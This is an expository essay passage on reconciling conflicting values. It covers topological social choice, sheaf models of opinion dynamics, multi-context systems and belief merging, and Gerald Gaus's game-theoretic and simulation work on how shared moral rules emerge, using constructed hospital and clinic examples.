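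1. Let the first friend's favourite spot move once around the lake while the second's stays put. The picnic spot moves continuously and ends where it began, so it goes around some whole number of times, n, which may be zero or negative.
2. By anonymity, it also goes around n times if the second friend's favourite moves and the first's stays put.
3. If both favourites move around together, continuity implies that the picnic spot goes around as many times in total as if they had moved one after the other, which is 2n.
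4. But the friends now always want the same spot, so by unanimity the picnic spot goes around exactly once. No whole number n makes 2n equal 1.

On a straight beach, they could take the midpoint. Chichilnisky and Heal (1983), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for a resolution of the social choice paradox*, showed that a rule with the three properties exists exactly when the space of possible preferences is *contractible*, which means it can shrink continuously to a single point within itself. A straight beach is contractible, but the shore of a lake isn't, because of the hole in the middle. Chichilnisky and Heal describe contractibility as a generalization of conditions such as single-peakedness.

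The theorem needs the space to be equivalent in shape to one built from finitely many simple pieces. For connected spaces of this kind, *On the Topological Social Choice Problem* (Weinberger, 2002) shows that such a rule can exist, even for a single fixed group size of two or more, only if the space is contractible. Without the finiteness condition, some spaces that aren't contractible also allow such rules.

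Several topologists conjectured that contractibility also determines when groups can avoid the impossibility in Arrow's theorem, which concerns rankings and doesn't require continuity. Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol found a counterexample. Suppose there are two right-wing parties and one left-wing party, and neither of two voters ever ranks the left-wing party in the middle. The first voter decides which right-wing party ranks higher, and the second decides whether both of them go above or below the left-wing party. This rule always gives a proper ranking and meets Arrow's other conditions, even though the space of possible preferences isn't contractible. The rule is also polycentric, and it works because neither voter's decision can overturn the other's.

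*Condorcet's Paradox as Non-Orientability* (Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko, 2026), a more recent preprint, applies topology to cycles themselves. It represents each of the six possible rankings of three options as a triangle. Triangles that share a side represent rankings that differ by a swap of two neighbouring options, and the six triangles form a circular band. The band has two edges, one for each direction in which a cycle can run.

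In some settings, a cycle is acceptable. Rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock, and reversing these rules would give a different but equally playable game. But if preferences must be transitive, either cycle implies that every option is both better and worse than every other. Livson and colleagues therefore treat the two cycles as the same contradiction and glue the two edges of the band together. Because the cycles run in opposite directions, the gluing requires a twist, and the result is a Klein bottle. If they first cover the two edges with patches and glue those together, they get another surface, the projective plane. Neither surface is *orientable*, which means a clock face could slide along some path and come back running anticlockwise.

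They use this to restate Arrow's theorem: if a rule meets his conditions of unanimity, independence and non-dictatorship, the surface that represents its possible results isn't orientable. The restatement is elegant, but it doesn't provide a new way to avoid the theorem's conclusion, because they give the surface its twist exactly when the rule can produce a cycle.

Their distinction between two kinds of cycle is more useful for the hospital. The boards' rulings form a cycle, like the rules of rock-paper-scissors, and they contradict each other only when somebody has to fit all three into one ranking.

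## How can different value systems be linked without being merged?

The hospital network could leave each board's values alone and specify only how the three boards must fit together where their work meets, instead of fitting their rulings into one ranking. Two formal tools describe such arrangements. One treats values as numbers that people express selectively in public, and the other treats them as separate systems of rules that can refer to each other.

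### What people think and what they say

Hansen and Ghrist (2020), in *Opinion Dynamics on Discourse Sheaves*, put a sheaf on a social network to model people whose public statements can differ from their private opinions. In a *discourse sheaf*, each node holds one person's opinions, with a number for each topic they care about. Positive numbers mean support, negative numbers mean opposition, and numbers further from zero mean stronger feelings. Each link has its own set of topics that the two people discuss. A linear map at each end of the link turns that person's opinions into what they say to the other.

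Two people can form opinions on a shared question without having any private topic in common. In one of Hansen and Ghrist's examples, a pair is deciding whether to have lunch at a pub. One likes sandwiches and the other dislikes long walks. Neither starts with an opinion about the pub, but each can work one out from their own preference.

In a constructed example, Dora and Eli are discussing whether their hospital should open a hospice wing. Dora supports it because it would comfort dying patients and relieve their families. She gives the first reason a weight of 3 and the second a weight of 1, and when asked how strongly she supports the wing, she states the sum, 4. Eli cares only about freeing beds on other wards. He gives that reason a weight of 2, so he states 2.

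Let x be the list of everyone's private opinions, here (3, 1, 2). For a link e between people u and v, the difference between their statements is

(δx)ₑ = Fᵥxᵥ − Fᵤxᵤ

where Fᵤ and Fᵥ are the maps from their opinions to their statements. If δx is zero on every link, all the statements match and the opinions form a global section. The *sheaf Laplacian* is L = δᵀδ, where δᵀ is the transpose of δ. Applied to x, it shows how each opinion contributes to the public disagreement. For Dora and Eli, Lx = (2, 2, −2), which means that both of Dora's opinions are too high for agreement and Eli's is too low.

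Hansen and Ghrist then let opinions change in whatever direction reduces public disagreement fastest:

dx/dt = −αLx

The positive number α sets the speed. In the example, this works as follows:

1. Dora's statement is 4 and Eli's is 2, so the gap d is 2.
2. Each of Dora's opinions falls at the rate αd, and Eli's rises at the same rate.
3. Dora's statement is the sum of two falling opinions, so it falls twice as fast as Eli's rises. The statements meet at 8/3.
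4. Dora ends up with (7/3, 1/3) and Eli with 8/3.

Their statements now match, but Dora still cares more about patients' comfort than about families' relief, by the same margin of 2. In older models, everyone has opinions on the same topics and states them candidly, so a connected group always ends up at its average opinion. If Dora and Eli had each held a single opinion, Dora's at 4 and Eli's at 2, both would have ended at 3.

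Hansen and Ghrist prove that, from any starting point, opinions converge exponentially fast to the nearest global section, which is the orthogonal projection of the starting opinions onto the space of global sections. This happens because L is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so the part of x that causes disagreement decays while the rest stays constant.

### What can go wrong

Convergence doesn't guarantee that anyone keeps their values. Dora kept her order of priorities because her statement gave both opinions equal weight. Suppose she started from (3, 2) and gave comfort double weight, while Eli was firmly opposed at −4. She would end at (−1, 0), with her priorities reversed.

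The process can also erase opinions. Suppose three colleagues each have one opinion about the same proposal. They are all candid, except that the third tells the first the opposite of what he thinks. For every pair of statements to match, the first must agree with the second, the second with the third, and the first with the reverse of the third. Only an opinion of zero satisfies all three conditions, so they all end up with no opinion. With any two of the links, they could have held matching nonzero opinions, so the loop causes the problem here too.

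It's also easy to merge values by accident. Suppose the hospital boards start with the scores of 2 and 1 from the earlier averaging example, and each pair of boards must publicly give the same score to the consideration they share. The flow then moves every score to the average, so no board has a ruling left. Whoever decides what the boards must say to each other can therefore change what the boards value.

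Another problem is that the nearest global section depends on the units. Suppose Eli records his opinion as 4 on a scale twice as fine, and halves it when he speaks. He still starts by stating 2, and Dora's starting view is also unchanged, but their statements now meet at about 2.22 instead of 2.67, so Dora moves further than before. The example of the three doctors raised the same difficulty in comparing scores between people, and the Laplacian doesn't remove it.

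### People who won't budge

In the basic model everybody compromises. Hansen and Ghrist also consider stubborn people, who influence others but never change. If Eli refuses to move from 2, both of Dora's opinions fall by 1, and she ends at (2, 0). With several stubborn people, full agreement may be impossible. Someone with one neighbour who always says 2 and another who always says −2 settles at 0 and disagrees with both. In general, the flexible people settle on the opinions that minimize the total squared disagreement.

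People can also be reluctant, but not completely unwilling, to change their opinions. Hansen and Ghrist model this by giving each person an imaginary "parent" who always holds that person's original opinions and keeps pulling the person back toward them.

A person can also be stubborn about some things and not others, which seems closer to how values usually work. In the preprint *Selective Adaptation of Beliefs and Communication on Cellular Sheaves*, Bosca and Ghrist (2026) let each person fix some opinions and leave the rest free. They prove that the free opinions still converge, and that people change them no more than they need to.

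Suppose Dora won't compromise on patients' comfort but is flexible about families' relief. If Eli is flexible too, she ends at (3, 0) and he ends at 3. If he isn't, she ends at (3, −1) and states 2. She has kept her core value but now opposes families' relief, which she used to support. When one value is fixed, the whole compromise has to come from the others, so a group that protects a sacred principle may give up a good deal on its other values.

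Under *bounded confidence*, people ignore anyone whose statements are too far from their own. If Dora and Eli disregard differences of 1.5 or more, neither changes their opinion. Opinions are stable whenever the statements of each linked pair either match exactly or differ by at least the threshold, so a network can settle into separate camps. The camps needn't be hostile, but nothing in the model helps them deal with each other.

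### Changing the words instead

Dora and Eli could also keep their opinions and change how they express them, which Hansen and Ghrist call "learning to lie". The maps from opinions to statements change only as much as needed to make the statements match.

In Hansen and Ghrist's example, one person holds an opinion of −4, another holds an opinion of 1, and both at first state their opinions candidly. The maps settle where both state about 0.7, so the person who first expressed strong opposition now expresses mild support.

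Dora and Eli need less drastic changes. Dora learns to count comfort at 4/7 of its real strength and relief at 6/7, while Eli learns to multiply his opinion by 9/7. Both then state 18/7 (about 2.57). Dora understates her support and Eli overstates his, but both still support the wing.

In practice, people probably change their opinions and their language together. Bosca and Ghrist prove that if language adapts much faster than opinions, people's statements can match before their opinions have moved far. They call this "surface harmony". If Dora and Eli adapted their language ten times as fast as their opinions, their opinions would move by at most about 0.03 in total, compared with 1.15 when only their opinions changed. If opinions adapt much faster than language, people change their opinions to fit a fixed way of talking.

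It also matters who adapts. Bosca and Ghrist describe "accommodation", in which a newcomer learns to speak like established members, and "outreach", in which someone with firm views adjusts how they present them to a more open-minded neighbour. When only one side adapts its language, the whole burden falls on that side. In their illustration of accommodation, the flexible person ends up saying almost nothing.

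### Is surface harmony coherence?

Hansen and Ghrist describe two supporters and two critics of a politician discussing that politician. The critics are frank with each other but politely pretend to agree with the supporters. The statements match within each pair of people, so this is a global section, and it can last indefinitely.

Whether this counts as coherence depends on what the statements are for. People can be coherent in practice without revealing their reasons. Dora's sum hides her two reasons much as a vote would, but it is an honest summary. If she and Eli both state 18/7 and both vote to fund the wing, they have coordinated about as well as if they had changed their minds.

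A reversed statement is more dangerous, because other people may rely on it. If a doctor says she accepts the rule that the sickest patient gets the bed and then quietly admits whoever has waited longest, the public statements match but the hospital lacks practical coherence. False statements also hide how little support a rule has. The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) that this helps explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked stable until shortly before they fell.

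Bosca and Ghrist are more optimistic about some of these outcomes. They show that, under certain conditions, people who can adapt both their opinions and their language never reach agreement by ceasing to have opinions or to communicate. They conclude that agreement then reflects "genuine accommodation rather than disengagement". But this rules out only silence and indifference, and people can stay fully engaged while lying to each other.

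A better test is whether the harmony would survive if everyone learned what the others really thought. Eli would lose nothing by learning Dora's two reasons, so their agreement passes. The politician's supporters would learn that half of the other supporters disagreed with them. At a dinner party, such a discovery would only be embarrassing, and most people would prefer the polite lie. But it could end a governing coalition, so matching statements within one are weak evidence of coherence.

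The sheaf alone is not enough to apply this test. It contains private opinions because the modeler put them in, but real people hear only each other's statements.

### Rules that refer to other bodies

Some values don't fit on a numerical scale. A clinic's duty of confidentiality is more like a rule with exceptions, and the exceptions may depend on what another body does. *Equilibria in Heterogeneous Nonmonotonic Multi-Context Systems* (Brewka and Eiter, 2007) proposed a framework that suits such cases better. A *multi-context system* consists of several *contexts*, each with its own information and logic, connected by *bridge rules*. A typical bridge rule adds a statement to one context if a second accepts p and a third doesn't accept q.

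*Managed Multi-Context Systems*, by Brewka, Eiter and colleagues, describes a drug company whose database uses information from a public health database about which bacteria cause which illnesses. The bridge rule that imports this information marks the resulting conclusions as "likely", so the company doesn't confuse them with the results of clinical trials. The two databases work together but stay separate, and neither has to use the other's standard of evidence.

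The system has no common theory. It has an *equilibrium* when every context accepts what its own information and the applicable bridge rules support. In symbols, a state S = (S₁, …, Sₙ) lists what each context accepts, and it is an equilibrium if, for every context i,

Sᵢ ∈ ACCᵢ(kbᵢ ∪ appᵢ(S))

Here, kbᵢ is the context's own information, appᵢ(S) is the information its bridge rules add in state S, and ACCᵢ gives the sets of conclusions the context's logic allows.

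### Sharing a record

Suppose a hospital and a clinic each hold a copy of a patient's record, and a relative asks both of them for it. Each withholds the record unless a rule gives it a reason to share. In the first version of this constructed example, neither wants to be the only one to take the risk:

- The hospital shares if the clinic shares.
- The clinic shares if the hospital shares.

In the second version, the hospital keeps its rule. The clinic thinks that somebody should help the relative, but that two offices shouldn't release a private record when one is enough. So it releases the record only if the hospital doesn't.

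| Hospital | Clinic | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Shares | Equilibrium | Clinic must withhold |
| Shares | Withholds | Both must change | Hospital must withhold |
| Withholds | Shares | Both must change | Hospital must share |
| Withholds | Withholds | Equilibrium | Clinic must share |

The first version has two equilibria, and the rules don't determine which one happens, so the relative might get two copies or none. Logicians sometimes remove this ambiguity with a stricter definition. According to *Contextual and Possibilistic Reasoning for Coalition Formation* (2020), a system whose bridge rules never use "not" has exactly one *grounded* equilibrium, which contains only what the contexts can derive without assuming it first. In this case, both bodies withhold. This is sensible if breaking confidentiality needs a positive reason, but it means that two bodies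 that would each share if the other went first never share.

The second version has no equilibrium. If the hospital shares, the clinic must withhold, which means the hospital must withhold too. But then the clinic must share, so the hospital must share again. Neither body contradicts itself, and each could follow its rule if the other's behaviour were fixed, so the conflict comes entirely from how the rules connect.

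*Preferential Multi-Context Systems* (2015) explains a method of repair that Thomas Eiter and colleagues developed. A *diagnosis* identifies bridge rules to remove, or to apply unconditionally, so that the system has an equilibrium again. Changing one rule is enough here, and there are four ways to do it:

- Remove the clinic's rule, and both withhold.
- Remove the hospital's rule, and only the clinic shares.
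- Make the hospital share unconditionally, and only the hospital shares.
- Make the clinic share unconditionally, and both share.

All four repairs are equally sound logically, and together they produce every possible outcome. Choosing a repair therefore means deciding whether the relative gets the record and who takes responsibility for sharing it. A diagnosis can identify the parties' options, but they still need an accepted way to choose one.

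If every context is consistent by itself, removing all the bridge rules always restores an equilibrium. This is the formal equivalent of letting the groups separate, and it sacrifices whatever the links were meant to achieve.

Ordinary bridge rules can only add information. Brewka and colleagues extended the framework so that rules can also delete or revise what a context already accepts, which matters when one body's decision requires another to abandon a policy. They also show how to design contexts so that each remains internally consistent in every equilibrium, but an equilibrium may still not exist, as in the case of the hospital and the clinic. Hansen and Ghrist's process always settles because opinions can shrink by any amount, even to nothing, whereas the clinic's duty can't be partly reduced.

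### Merging the rules

Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez took the opposite approach in *Merging Information Under Constraints* (2002). *Belief merging* turns several sets of beliefs into one set that satisfies given constraints. If the sources are consistent with each other and with the constraints, the result simply combines them. Otherwise, a standard method keeps whichever possibilities allowed by the constraints have the smallest total distance from the sources.

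Suppose the three boards' rulings are the sources, and the constraint is that the result must be a ranking. A ranking can't contain all three rulings, but it can contain any two. Three rankings do this:

1. Need, expected benefit, waiting time
2. Expected benefit, waiting time, need
3. Waiting time, need, expected benefit

Each of the three rankings overturns one ruling, so all three are equally close to the sources. The merged result is that one of them is correct, with no indication of which. Konieczny and Pino Pérez distinguish methods that favour the majority from methods meant to avoid leaving any source too dissatisfied, but the standard examples of both give the same answer here.

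Merging therefore doesn't help the nurse who has to choose between P, Q and R. The merged body also can't settle the cases that board 1 could decide alone, because one of the three surviving rankings puts expected benefit above need. The linked boards can answer every question about two considerations but none about all three, whereas the merged body can't answer either kind.

This case is unusually bad for merging because it is perfectly symmetrical. Merging works much better when most sources agree, or when one body has to act on a single set of beliefs. For example, a hospital pharmacy should probably merge its lists of patients' allergies.

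*From contradiction to conciliation* (Lambert and Hespel, 2011) proposes a different way to combine opposing positions without erasing them. It defines a *conciliation* as a kind of sheaf in reverse, using "sheaf" in Heng's stricter sense, where matching pieces come from one whole. In a conciliation, positions that contradict each other locally can count as the same at a higher level if and only if exactly one deeper element leads to all of them. For instance, two courts might give opposite readings of an ambiguous law, and a national government could treat both as applications of that law. This pattern is familiar from constitutions and scriptures, but a shared text doesn't settle a case in which only one reading can prevail. The paper's worked examples are also purely mathematical.

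### Evidence from real disputes

There is very little evidence about how well either kind of link works for real values. Hansen and Ghrist use made-up examples, and Bosca and Ghrist illustrate their theorems with small made-up networks. The examples of multi-context systems described above concern databases and exchanges of information, not groups that disagree about what is right.

Wolf and Monod (2023) wrote in *Topological Community Detection* that nobody had yet applied a sheaf model of social networks to real data. They used the sociologist Wayne Zachary's network of 34 karate club members from the early 1970s. In one test, they gave the members random simulated opinions, applied a bounded confidence model and grouped neighbours who ended up agreeing. They report groupings close to the best possible on a standard measure of how well a network divides into communities.

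The test used real friendships but artificial opinions. Zachary's club eventually split over a dispute about the price of lessons, but Wolf and Monod's model had no information about what the members thought of the price. Its success therefore shows that the method can find clusters in a network, but not that it can represent a disagreement.

A proper test would need to measure people's private opinions and public statements separately. Deliberative polls might be a good place to start, because researchers could compare each participant's questionnaires with what that person said to the others. If the questionnaires and statements came closer together over the weekend, people would have changed their minds or become more candid. If participants' statements converged with one another while their questionnaires stayed the same, the agreement would be surface harmony.

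## Can common rules arise without a central plan?

In a sheaf model or a multi-context system, someone outside the group decides how its members are linked. Most real groups have no such person, so their members have to reach common rules by responding to each other. Gerald Gaus spent his last years studying whether people can do this when they disagree about justice. He used two small games and some computer simulations to study this.

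### Two games about justice

Suppose Alf and Betty run the only two clinics in a town. Alf thinks justice requires treating the sickest patient first, and Betty thinks it requires treating whoever has waited longest. Either clinic could use either rule. Gaus describes two ways in which people like Alf and Betty might rank the results. (The names are his, but the clinics are a constructed example.)

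| Alf's clinic | Betty's clinic | Go Your Own Way (Alf, Betty) | Reconciliation Game (Alf, Betty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickest first | Sickest first | 1st, 4th | 1st, 2nd |
| Sickest first | Longest wait first | 2nd, 2nd | 3rd, 3rd |
| Longest wait first | Sickest first | 3rd, 3rd | 4th, 4th |
| Longest wait first | Longest wait first | 4th, 1st | 2nd, 1st |

In game theory, a result is an *equilibrium* if neither person could do better by changing only their own choice. In Go Your Own Way, the only equilibrium is for each person to act on their own view. If both clinics treated the sickest first, Betty could get her second-ranked outcome instead of her fourth by returning to her own rule. Alf could do the same if both clinics treated the longest-waiting first.

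People play this game if they believe they ought to do what everyone ought to do, even if nobody else does it. Many people see this as the core of morality, because it means following one's conscience. But Alf and Betty will each think the other is acting unjustly, and they may punish each other with gossip or insults. Gaus cites evidence that people tend to retaliate when punished for something they don't consider wrong.

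In the Reconciliation Game, both players would rather share the other's rule than follow their own rule alone. This gives two equilibria, one for each shared rule. If both clinics treat the sickest first, Betty gets her second choice, and switching to her own rule would leave her with her third. She still thinks the shared rule is less just than hers. The game doesn't determine which of the two rules they end up with.

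People rank the results this way if they think justice is partly a relation between people, which nobody can bring about alone. When both clinics follow one rule, patients know what to expect and each doctor can hold the other to it. Kant similarly said that even good-natured people live without justice if each does only what seems right to them.

According to Gaus, which game someone plays depends on how important just relations with others are to them and how much less just they find the other person's rule. Suppose Alf gives his own rule 10 points for justice and Betty's 7, and adds 4 points if both clinics follow the same rule. Sharing Betty's rule is worth 11 to him and following his own alone is worth 10, so he would join her. If he gave her rule only 4 points, sharing it would be worth 8 and he would keep his own. He reconciles when the points he adds for sharing a rule exceed the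 difference in justice he sees between the two rules.

Alf and Betty may also differ in how much they want to reconcile. If Alf would share either rule but Betty would follow only her own, Alf does best by joining her, and the only equilibrium is for both to follow Betty's rule. The less accommodating person therefore gets their way, which gives everyone a reason to seem more stubborn than they are.

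### Why not agree on a contract?

Social contract theorists also try to derive common rules from private judgments, by imagining an agreement. Locke argued that life would be so bad if everyone acted on their own view of justice that sensible people would accept a common authority. Rawls started with people who were reasonable in his sense and so already wanted common terms.

Gaus's main criticism of both is roughly this:

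1. People need a contract because they reason differently about justice.
2. For the same reason, they disagree about how much to give up for the sake of shared rules.
3. A contract theorist has to fix in advance who takes part, what they disagree about, how much they want to reconcile and what happens if they fail.
4. So the theorist assumes an answer to one of the disagreements that the contract was meant to handle.

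Gaus calls this *normalizing* the parties. The contract theorist excludes someone who puts conscience before peace from the start, without refuting them. According to Barrett, Gjesdal and colleagues in *Jerry Gaus*, Gaus came to think that his own book *The Order of Public Reason* (2011) had a similar fault, because it didn't allow enough for disagreement about how much to reconcile, and even with whom.

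One might object that Gaus normalizes people too, since he assumes that everyone has evaluative standards, a way of sorting the world and so on. In *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems* (Gaus, 2018), he replies that any theory needs a defined subject, but that he doesn't go on to sort perspectives into reasonable and unreasonable ones. This reply is fair, because a simulation can include people who care nothing for reconciliation and show what happens, whereas a contract has to leave them out.

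His other objection is that the parties couldn't know what they were agreeing to. Suppose three societies adopt a moral rule against religious arguments in debates about basic justice, and everyone obeys it. In the first, religious citizens withdraw from politics. In the second, they stay active but have some misgivings. In the third, secular citizens take the rule as proof that religious arguments are worthless and become more contemptuous. Citizens' relations with each other are very different in the three societies, even though everyone follows the same rule. Someone who had to approve the rule beforehand would need to predict how people with many different values would react to it, and then to each other's reactions.

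This seems right about large, unfamiliar changes. It is less convincing about small ones, because people can try them out and reverse them, and a contract could include a procedure for doing that.

### The eligible set

If nobody decides in advance how much people should compromise, each person has to set their own limit. Gaus's *socially eligible set* contains every proposed rule that everyone in a group, or as close to everyone as possible, has enough reason to endorse and follow. People can disagree about which of these rules is best, but each of them would accept any of the rules if their society had settled on it.

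Suppose a third doctor, Carla, opens a clinic in the town. The three doctors consider four rules: sickest first, longest wait first, a lottery, and a points system that combines sickness and waiting time.

| Doctor | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Alf | Sickest, points, longest wait, *no shared rule*, lottery |
| Betty | Longest wait, points, lottery, sickest, *no shared rule* |
| Carla | Lottery, points, longest wait, *no shared rule*, sickest |

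Alf would rather have no shared rule than a lottery, and Carla would rather have none than treat the sickest first. That leaves the points system, which Alf and Carla prefer, and treating whoever has waited longest, which Betty prefers. All three would follow either rule.

A society can move from one eligible rule to another by passing a law, and Gaus thinks democratic legislation is indispensable for reforming the most basic rules. Rules can also change informally because they are vague. When Gaus was a boy, adults could smack children but not use too much violence, and it was unclear how much was too much. People gradually interpreted the rule more strictly, and smacking a child in a supermarket, which had once attracted little notice, came to be seen as breaking a basic rule.

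### What the simulations show

The eligible set doesn't determine which rule people will adopt, or whether they will all adopt the same one. *Self-organizing moral systems* (Gaus, 2018) explores this with *agent-based models*, which simulate many individuals who each follow simple instructions. Without a contract or central plan, each agent acts on its own view of justice, including how important reconciliation is, and responds to what the others have chosen.

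In the essay, reprinted in *Public Reason and Diversity*, Gaus distinguishes four types of agents that weigh reconciliation differently, including "linear agents" and "quasi-Kantians". Judging by their names, linear agents give a rule more weight in proportion to the number of others who follow it, while quasi-Kantians depend much less on what others do. There are two basic models and a variant in which agents care about the choices of different *reference groups*, some of them polarized, rather than everyone's choices.

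Agents often came to share one rule, in some cases even when their moral views were polarized. This happened because a rule becomes more attractive as more agents follow it. The resulting cascade can eventually include agents who strongly prefer another rule and don't much value reconciliation. But with a random mix of types, linear agents and quasi-Kantians could halt convergence.

Gaus also found that making a population more diverse could sometimes make agreement on a common rule more likely, although people usually treat diversity as an obstacle to it. In his view, high diversity tends to keep a cascade going.

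### Five doctors and a new rule

A much simpler, made-up model shows how this can happen. Five doctors run separate clinics, and all of them treat the longest-waiting patient first. Someone suggests treating the sickest first. Each doctor scores both rules by how just they think each one is, adds a point for every other doctor who follows it, and switches if the new rule scores higher.

| Doctor | Extra points for the new rule's justice | Others who must switch first |
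|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 |
| D | −1 | 3 |
| E | −3 | 4 |

The last column gives each doctor's *threshold*. Doctor C, for example, needs two others on the new rule. If one other is on the new rule and three are on the old, C's totals are 1 + 1 = 2 for the new rule and 3 for the old one. If two are on each, the new rule's total is higher, at 3 to 2.

1. A switches alone.
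2. B now sees one other doctor on the new rule and switches.
3. C sees two, D then sees three and E finally sees four, so everyone ends up on the new rule.

Now suppose all five doctors are like C. Their average opinion is the same as before, and they all think the new rule is more just. But each is waiting for two others to act first, so nobody acts.

In a third group, C thinks the old rule is slightly more just and has a threshold of 3. The thresholds are then 0, 1, 3, 3 and 4. A and B switch and everyone else stays, which leaves one network of two doctors and another of three. This group differs from the first only in one person's opinion, and only by 2 points. Someone who saw only the two results might wrongly conclude that the first group had much more similar values.

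The starting point matters just as much. If the five identical doctors had begun with the new rule, they would all have kept it, because each would see the other four following it. If they began with the old rule and two of them agreed to try the new one for a month, the other three would join and the change would last. So everyone may follow a rule because of an accident, and its survival is weak evidence that people think it is the best one.

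### Does diversity help?

The example of the five doctors doesn't quite prove Gaus's point. The identical doctors already shared a rule, so diversity would have helped them change it rather than agree on one. In the third group, diversity broke up an existing agreement.

In a better test, five doctors each start with the rule they think is more just, with the same scoring as before. Three prefer sickest first and two prefer longest wait first. If each prefers their own rule by 3 points, the split is permanent, because a doctor in the minority scores 3 + 1 = 4 by staying and 3 by switching.

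With camps of the same size, the outcome can change if the doctors' opinions vary in strength. Suppose the three prefer sickest first by 5, 3 and 1 points, and the two prefer longest wait first by 1 and 3. In the smaller camp, the doctor with the milder opinion scores 2 by staying and 3 by switching, so she switches. Her colleague is then alone and scores 3 by staying and 4 by switching, so he switches too, and all five doctors end up using sickest first.

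So diversity can produce agreement, provided some people hold their opinions mildly enough to move first. It can also prevent agreement, because the last doctor would hold out alone if he preferred his rule by 5 points. Gaus claims only that some patterns of diversity help, and these cases support that.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter found something similar in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He imagined 100 people who each join a riot once a certain number of others have. That number, the person's threshold, averages 25 across the group. When the thresholds are close together, hardly anyone riots. As their standard deviation (a measure of spread) rises past about 12, the number of rioters jumps from about six to nearly everyone. If the thresholds are much more spread out than that, the number of rioters falls again. This kind of cascade can spread a bad practice as easily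 as a good one.

Diversity may also be useful after people have settled on a rule. Gaus compares a society where everyone thinks the current rule is best to a field with only one crop, which does well until conditions change. He suggests that strict sexual rules made more sense before effective contraception and antibiotics, and that societies with a tradition of dissent could adapt more quickly afterwards. This is plausible, but he offers it as an illustration and doesn't measure whether less diverse societies adapted more slowly.

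Unlike these models, some experiments provide evidence about how actual people behave. In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (2015), Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly paired people online and paid them if both suggested the same name for a face. When anyone could meet anyone, the whole group came to use one name without trying to. When people only met a few neighbours, different names survived in different parts of the network. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Centola and colleagues found that a committed minority of about a quarter of the group could overturn an established name.

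These experiments show that common rules can arise without a central plan, and that the pattern of contact between people affects whether they settle on one rule. But the participants had no moral reason to prefer one name over another. People who thought a rule was unjust would presumably be harder to persuade to adopt it.

### The people who join last

The first group of doctors ended in complete agreement, but this left E worse off than if nobody had moved, even though each step was voluntary. Before the change, E scored 7: 3 for the old rule's justice and 4 for sharing it with everyone. Afterwards, E scored only the 4 for sharing. E joined because staying behind would have scored 3.

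A simulation that records only whether everyone follows one rule would count this as a success. Gaus's standard is stricter, because he wants people to endorse the shared rule morally. If Betty follows Alf's rule only out of self-interest, he says, she won't hold herself accountable for breaking it. This standard separates a doctor who thinks the new rule is good enough from one who follows it for fear of losing patients or friends. But their behaviour looks the same, and fear can set off the same kind of cascade.

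E might keep the old rule if only some doctors' choices mattered to E. Suppose D and E care only about sharing a rule with each other. A, B and C switch as before, but D now scores 2 by staying with E and 0 by switching, so D and E both keep the old rule. They don't have to follow the majority, but the town doesn't end up with a single rule.

### Many overlapping networks

Gaus doesn't regard a split like this as a failure, because people in a polycentric moral order all need to share only its fundamental rules. People answer for breaking a rule only to others who share it. A vegetarian professor can criticize vegetarian friends for eating meat, but not strangers in a sandwich shop, though she may still believe that everyone ought to give up meat. She can demand evidence from her students without demanding it from her pastor during a sermon.

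The networks have to overlap. If people with similar values only shared rules with each other, they would lose the chance to learn from anyone else. In a polycentric order the vegetarian professor also belongs to a church, a university and a neighbourhood, each with different members. (The Ostroms' research on institutions, which Gaus draws on here, belongs to the next section.)

He gives the sexual morality of the 1960s as an example of a cascade that stopped partway. Students adopted new rules and many other people followed, but the old ones survived in many towns and rural areas and in much of the American South. The students could follow different rules from their neighbors because sex involves few people at a time. They couldn't informally change the rules of property, which work only if almost everyone observes the same ones. Network rules therefore work well only when groups can live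 by different rules without interfering with each other.

### Should people fight it out?

Some philosophers think Gaus is too keen on reconciliation. He reports that David Enoch considers people fighting over who is morally right a distinct improvement on Gaus's account. One argument for Enoch's view is that if Betty is right about justice, settling for Alf's rule means treating some patients unjustly. Another is that reformers have often achieved something important by refusing to settle.

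Gaus can answer that nobody has to accept a rule they consider worse than having no rule, because such a rule isn't in the eligible set. Betty can also follow Alf's rule while trying to persuade him to change it. Barrett and colleagues add that Gaus, in his reply to Enoch, distinguished social morality, meaning the rules people hold each other to, from morality in a more absolute sense. Betty can be right in the more absolute sense even though the town still needs a rule of social morality.

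This works for two clinics, but less well when the people a rule harms have no say. Slaveholders could have converged on rules about slavery that all of them endorsed. Gaus's definition would exclude those rules if enslaved people counted as members of the network, but abolitionists had to fight partly over whether they counted. A simulation has the same problem, since it contains only the agents that someone puts into it.

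### When opponents are pariahs

Everything so far depends on enough people being willing to share a rule they think is second best. In *How Can We do Political Philosophy?*, D'Agostino (2018) doubts that enough people still are. He is sympathetic to Gaus's project, but thinks people increasingly treat those with different social ideals as pariahs who don't deserve moral regard and aren't worth bargaining with. He says it is an open empirical question whether the people who can live with diversity outnumber those who can't. He had earlier raised the possibility that the eligible set is empty, which he called the "null hypothesis".

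Gaus accepts that some people, whom he calls "maximum integrity agents", will never reconcile. They value their own purity or integrity more than living with others. He declines to call them unreasonable and points out that hardly anyone rejects every shared rule. Most refuse particular rules in particular networks and take part in other networks.

He also thinks the hostility is largely political. A legislature has to make one decision for everybody, which tempts the majority to play a version of the first game that he calls "We Go My Way", in which the minority can't go its own way. Each side then waits to win the next election and do the same. Outside politics, he argues, American Democrats and Republicans share many rules about violence and property.

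That is surely true, and it shows that polarization hasn't destroyed the fundamental rules. But D'Agostino asked about people's willingness to accept rules they dislike, and shared rules against assault are little evidence of that, because hardly anyone dislikes them. Gaus's argument also depends on keeping many questions out of politics, and people disagree about which ones.

He gives abortion as an example of a dispute that inevitably becomes political, and suggests that letting localities and regions have different laws could at least reduce the hostility. This might help people who mainly object to living under the other side's law. It would help much less with someone who thinks abortion kills a person, or that a ban violates a basic right, because they also object to what happens in other regions.

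## Who should decide what?

Gaus suggested letting regions pass their own abortion laws. That would settle who decides, but not why it should be regions rather than towns, the national parliament or each patient. Research on polycentric government offers some evidence on how to divide up decisions, although most of it concerns water, fish and police patrols.

### From laboratories to city governments

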